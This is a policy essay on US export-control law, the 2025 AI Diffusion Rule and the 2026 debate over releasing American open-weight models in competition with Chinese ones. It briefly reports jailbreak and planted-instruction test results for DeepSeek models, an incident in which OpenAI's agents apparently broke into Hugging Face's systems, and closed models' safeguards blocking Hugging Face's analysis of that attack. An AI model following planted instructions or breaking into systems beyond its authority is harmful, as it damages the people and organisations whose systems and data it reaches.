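The quality criterion is close to the use-by-use comparison that the parity argument depends on. Officials have to compare the features that matter to the purpose of the control, so a better average score would not be enough. In August 2025, Qwen3-235B scored higher than gpt-oss-120b but needed at least twice as many processors. If the purpose was to keep a good model away from a military unit with one processor, the extra processors would matter. If the purpose was to slow down AI research, officials would also have to consider gpt-oss-120b's attention sink, which Xiaomi later copied, under "technological approach".

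The quantity criterion fits model weights badly. A country that needs a hundred foreign machines may have only ten, but it can copy a file as often as it likes. The definition also depends on military needs, so an American model could pass the test because it adds nothing to China's military potential, yet still save China's commercial labs months of work.

Under the regulation, a substitute from a third country also counts, so a model from France's Mistral could help show that an American control was ineffective. This makes sense when only the United States applies the control, since it cannot stop Mistral from publishing. It would make less sense if Western governments were deciding together what to restrict.

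The regulation also covers small gains that add up. A company refused a licence can ask for an assessment, and if BIS finds foreign availability, the Secretary approves that particular sale. But companies may not use this procedure to undo a control gradually, through shipments that together amount to a sufficient quantity. No similar check applies to a series of open releases that each add two points.

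Even when an item is available abroad, the President can keep the control if lifting it would harm national security. He must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to stop the supply. Negotiation could work with the Netherlands or Japan, but China has no reason to stop its own companies from supplying the item.

BIS applied the test to China in 2014, after a trade association of chip-equipment makers asked it to review the control on a type of plasma etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into silicon. The association argued that a Chinese company was making machines of comparable quality. Officials visited the company and a Chinese chip factory that used one of its machines, and in February 2015 BIS announced that the equipment met all four criteria (Federal Register, 2015).

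The control stayed in place at first. The United States coordinates many of its controls with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, so BIS proposed that the group remove this one. In May, BIS made the machines eligible for an existing licence exception for civilian customers, according to another Federal Register (2015) notice.

Officials had seen a Chinese machine working in a factory, which is better evidence of a substitute than a leaderboard ranking. But the process took almost seven months from request to announcement. A similar review of an AI model could be out of date by the time it was finished, since leading open models in 2026 were only about four months behind closed ones and new releases often changed the rankings within weeks.

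The United States relaxed export controls on encryption around 2000. That case is better known, but it does not illustrate this test. Foreign competition may have influenced the decision, but the law did not require a foreign availability review, because *Part 768* exempts encryption products that the government had moved from its list of military goods to its list of commercial ones.

### How the Diffusion Rule treated weaker models

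On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule on the export of advanced chips and AI models. The rule introduced a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" but left published weights uncontrolled.

The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow*. If that published model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a company could export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. The limit would rise whenever someone published a model that had taken more operations to train.

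This is the parity argument applied to closed models. But the rule compared models by training computation, which is only a rough guide to ability. Suppose a closed model used half as much computation as the best published model, but its developer's methods were 2.5 times as efficient as those used for the published model, the improvement Moonshot claims for Kimi K3 over K2. The closed model would be as good as one trained with the published model's methods and 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 times its computation. It would probably be better than the published model and still be exempt.

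Any open release, American or Chinese, could also have loosened the control on closed models. If Meta had released a very large Llama, American companies could have exported any closed model trained with less computation, even if no Chinese lab had built anything comparable.

The exemption for published weights had a different basis, because it applied no matter how far an open model surpassed the Chinese ones. An American company might have needed a licence to send its best closed model to a data centre abroad, but it would not have needed one to publish the same weights.

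The control on weights never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

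### From a warning to a policy of promotion

In its July 2024 report, NTIA treated downloads by Chinese developers as a drawback of open release, because the developers could save money and learn new techniques by using American weights. It still recommended monitoring open models for the time being rather than restricting them.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 treated worldwide use of American weights as a goal. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points to a section of the plan on encouraging open models. The Jerusalem Post reported that the administration wanted developers to release models that anyone in the world could download and modify. The Commerce Department was also to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

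The plan's justification is that open models could become global standards in business and research, so it matters whether they are American. OpenAI made the same case for gpt-oss less than two weeks later. The administration and OpenAI could also have used the parity argument to answer NTIA's worry about Chinese developers, but neither did.

### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute intensified sharply after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Eight days later, on 24 July 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Companies feared that Washington might ban Chinese models. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban and shared the coalition's letter in his first post on X.

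Nvidia's original version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that there were 235 by 2 August and interprets the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open models. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. It also includes Mozilla, Arena and Lambert's Interconnects AI, which supply some of the most quoted figures and opinions on how Chinese and American models compare.

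The signatories make four main arguments:

- Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without paying to train one or paying top prices for every task.
- Open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers.
- Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.
- Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and outsiders can find flaws in open models more easily.

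None of these is the parity argument. The letter does not mention China or discuss what a rival's labs could do with American weights. Its closest statement is a warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which concerns where companies develop models, not who downloads them.

Many signatories also have a commercial interest. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips beyond a few leading developers. Nvidia could sell more chips whether or not a release also helped Chinese labs, though that does not make the arguments wrong.

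Anthropic declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he disagreed with parts of Huang's statement because sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons from publicly available information. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models. But Amodei's objection is about misuse, so evidence that DeepSeek had nothing to gain would not answer it. To answer it, Huang would have to show that would-be attackers already had models as capable as the ones that worried Amodei, which might be stronger than any open model available in 2026.

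### What the White House and Congress did

In June, President Trump signed an order calling for a framework under which the government could test advanced models before release. Officials previewed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. Axios's *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it did not restrict open models after their release. Companies could voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a model.

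According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the preview that they were considering extending the framework to open models. The text was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The exemption does not appear to rest on the parity argument, because it has no condition about Chinese models and would also cover an American open model far better than Kimi K3. Administration officials have given other reasons for supporting open models. According to The Straits Times, the administration likes them because they give start-ups a cheaper and dependable alternative to closed services. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open models to become a leading choice around the world (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*,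 2026).

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, by contrast, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian warned that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Both were discussing competition for users, and neither said how much Chinese labs would learn from American weights.

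US Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from his office, the bill would have the Commerce Department find out what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also assess the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", including censorship, threats to personal data and help with chemical or biological weapons.

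These arguments are about adoption and security, but the bill would also require the department to publish a comparison of American and foreign-adversary models by cost, capability, performance and adoption. If officials broke the results down by task, people could check whether Chinese labs had a substitute for a given American release. Average scores would be much less useful for this.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that companies chose these models because they were cheap, could be freely customised and performed almost as well as the best. They also found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demanded.

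The chairmen compared the situation to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. Small American carriers had kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to spend billions of dollars to have it removed. The committees wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. This would extend an October order against DeepSeek in civilian agencies, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* explains.

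The administration was meanwhile considering a milder measure. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cited people familiar with the plan, who said that companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, would have to disclose this on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Like the committees' proposals, it was meant to reduce American dependence on Chinese models and did not address how American weights might help China.

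Few people in Washington make the parity argument, perhaps for political reasons. A politician who claims that Chinese labs would gain nothing from an American open model has to admit that the Chinese models are at least as good. Someone asking for public money or lighter rules would probably rather promise an American model that beats China's.

### Leading or merely matching

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* makes that promise explicitly. The think tank wants American open models to be "strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives", safe to publish, and no threat to other companies' intellectual property. It admits that few models would meet all three requirements.

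Leading American labs have asked Congress for antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese distillation. The think tank proposes granting it on the condition that labs publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It argues that American releases are currently one-off events that developers cannot plan around.

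The parity argument does not apply if these models are stronger than the Chinese ones. A modest lead would still not help Chinese labs much, and extending the calculation in the section on stronger releases would give an estimate of how the gain grows with the lead.

Suppose a Chinese lab would need g months to match the American model without it. For each month of that lead, the model initially speeds up the lab's research by 10 per cent, and the advantage shrinks steadily to zero as the lab catches up. The time saved is then

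0.1g × g / 2 = 0.05g² months.

To stay ahead, American developers would have to publish a better model each time China caught up, or about 12/g times a year. With 30-day months, the results are:

| American lead | Time saved per release | Releases per year | Time saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 days | 12 | 18 days |
| 2 months | 6 days | 6 | 36 days |
| 4 months | 24 days | 3 | 72 days |

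Doubling the lead quadruples the gain from each release but only doubles the gain over a year, because releases are half as frequent. Staying slightly ahead therefore helps Chinese labs less than staying far ahead. The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the table leaves out training data and copied methods. It also assumes that one release does not help China catch up with the next one sooner. Even so, a defender of the Manhattan Institute's plan would have to account for the yearly total as well as applying the parity argument to each release.

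American models could also win users by being cheaper, without being more capable. The Manhattan Institute thinks Chinese models win today largely on price, because many companies can host them and compete to offer the lowest rates. If an American model was cheaper because it needed less computation for each answer, Chinese labs short of chips would benefit as much as anyone. But a lab running the model on its own processors in China would not benefit from a price that was low only because American hosting companies had cut their profits or received public computing power.

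Security could be another reason to switch. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI tested models with common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Software agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. gpt-oss resisted such instructions at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

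A hospital or similar buyer might therefore prefer an American model that was harder to hijack than Kimi K3, even if it was no more capable. Moonshot could learn from that model how to make its own more secure. That would help Moonshot, but Americans who use its models might also welcome the improvement.

A more serious problem with the House committees' plan is that it could give Chinese labs, for free, part of what the committees accuse them of taking. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but they also recommend a national open-weight initiative with "lawful access" to leading American models for training. If this means training an open model on the outputs of closed ones, anyone could download weights with some of the closed models' abilities. Releasing weaker or more specialised models would limit what Chinese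 labs gain, but these might not offer the performance the committees say the market demands.

### Whether the benefits are worth it

The best reply is that an American release can be worthwhile even if it helps Chinese labs, because it may help American and allied users more. This reply does not rely on the parity argument.

Many of these users already depend on Chinese models. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. It told the House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. An American model would help Cursor do this, and would give the Japanese and Singaporean developers who build on DeepSeek and Qwen an alternative to them.

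The Manhattan Institute gives an example from cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It finished the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An American open model of similar ability could have done the work, and Chinese labs would have gained little from its release because they already had GLM-5.2.

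Chinese labs may also gain little from a release for practical reasons. DeepSeek and Alibaba already have strong models and are short of processors. A release may do more for a hospital or a small American company that has no way to build a model at all. It could even slow Chinese labs down by attracting some of their customers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses a similar comparison to argue that rules penalising open models at home would leave leadership in them to other countries.

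It is much harder to show that a release would preserve America's lead in the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little from an American open model weaker than their own, but Chinese labs would gain if it was stronger than theirs. Such a release would directly narrow the gap between the two countries' best models. Smaller American developers would also benefit, as Thinking Machines did from Kimi K2.5, and might eventually help widen the gap again.

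Someone who mainly wants American technology in the world's hospitals and factories might be more willing to accept a narrower gap with China than someone who thinks the most advanced models will decide military power. Neither side has estimates of how much time open releases save Chinese labs, or how much they benefit users, that would settle the disagreement.

### What remains if the rival gains nothing

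Even if a release gave Chinese labs nothing, it could still help criminals and terrorists, who cannot use the labs' unpublished models. If Alibaba had a private model as good as a new American release, but no open model came close, a fraudster would gain a great deal from the release even though Alibaba gained nothing.

Open Chinese models reduce this difference, because the fraudster can download them too, but they do not remove it. Few criminals could run Kimi K3 on 64 processors, but many could run a good model that fitted on a laptop. A strong general model can also be weak at dangerous tasks, as K3 was in the British and American tests on browser flaws. An open model with K3's general ability and an American model's hacking skills might add little to Moonshot's research but help attackers a lot. Defenders would get the same skills, so Commey weighs the harm they prevent against the added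 misuse.

A mistaken open-weight release would also be permanent. BIS can stop approving shipments of etching machines if it finds that it misjudged them, and the buyer will eventually need spare parts. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. If researchers discovered a dangerous ability a month after release, the provider of a closed model could block requests that use it or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model could only warn people and publish a safer version.

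Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The Manhattan Institute would require an independent evaluation before each release, and Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing its weights. But under the White House framework of August 2026, the government reviews only closed models, so an American company could publish the weights of a model stronger than any Chinese one without the government testing it first.
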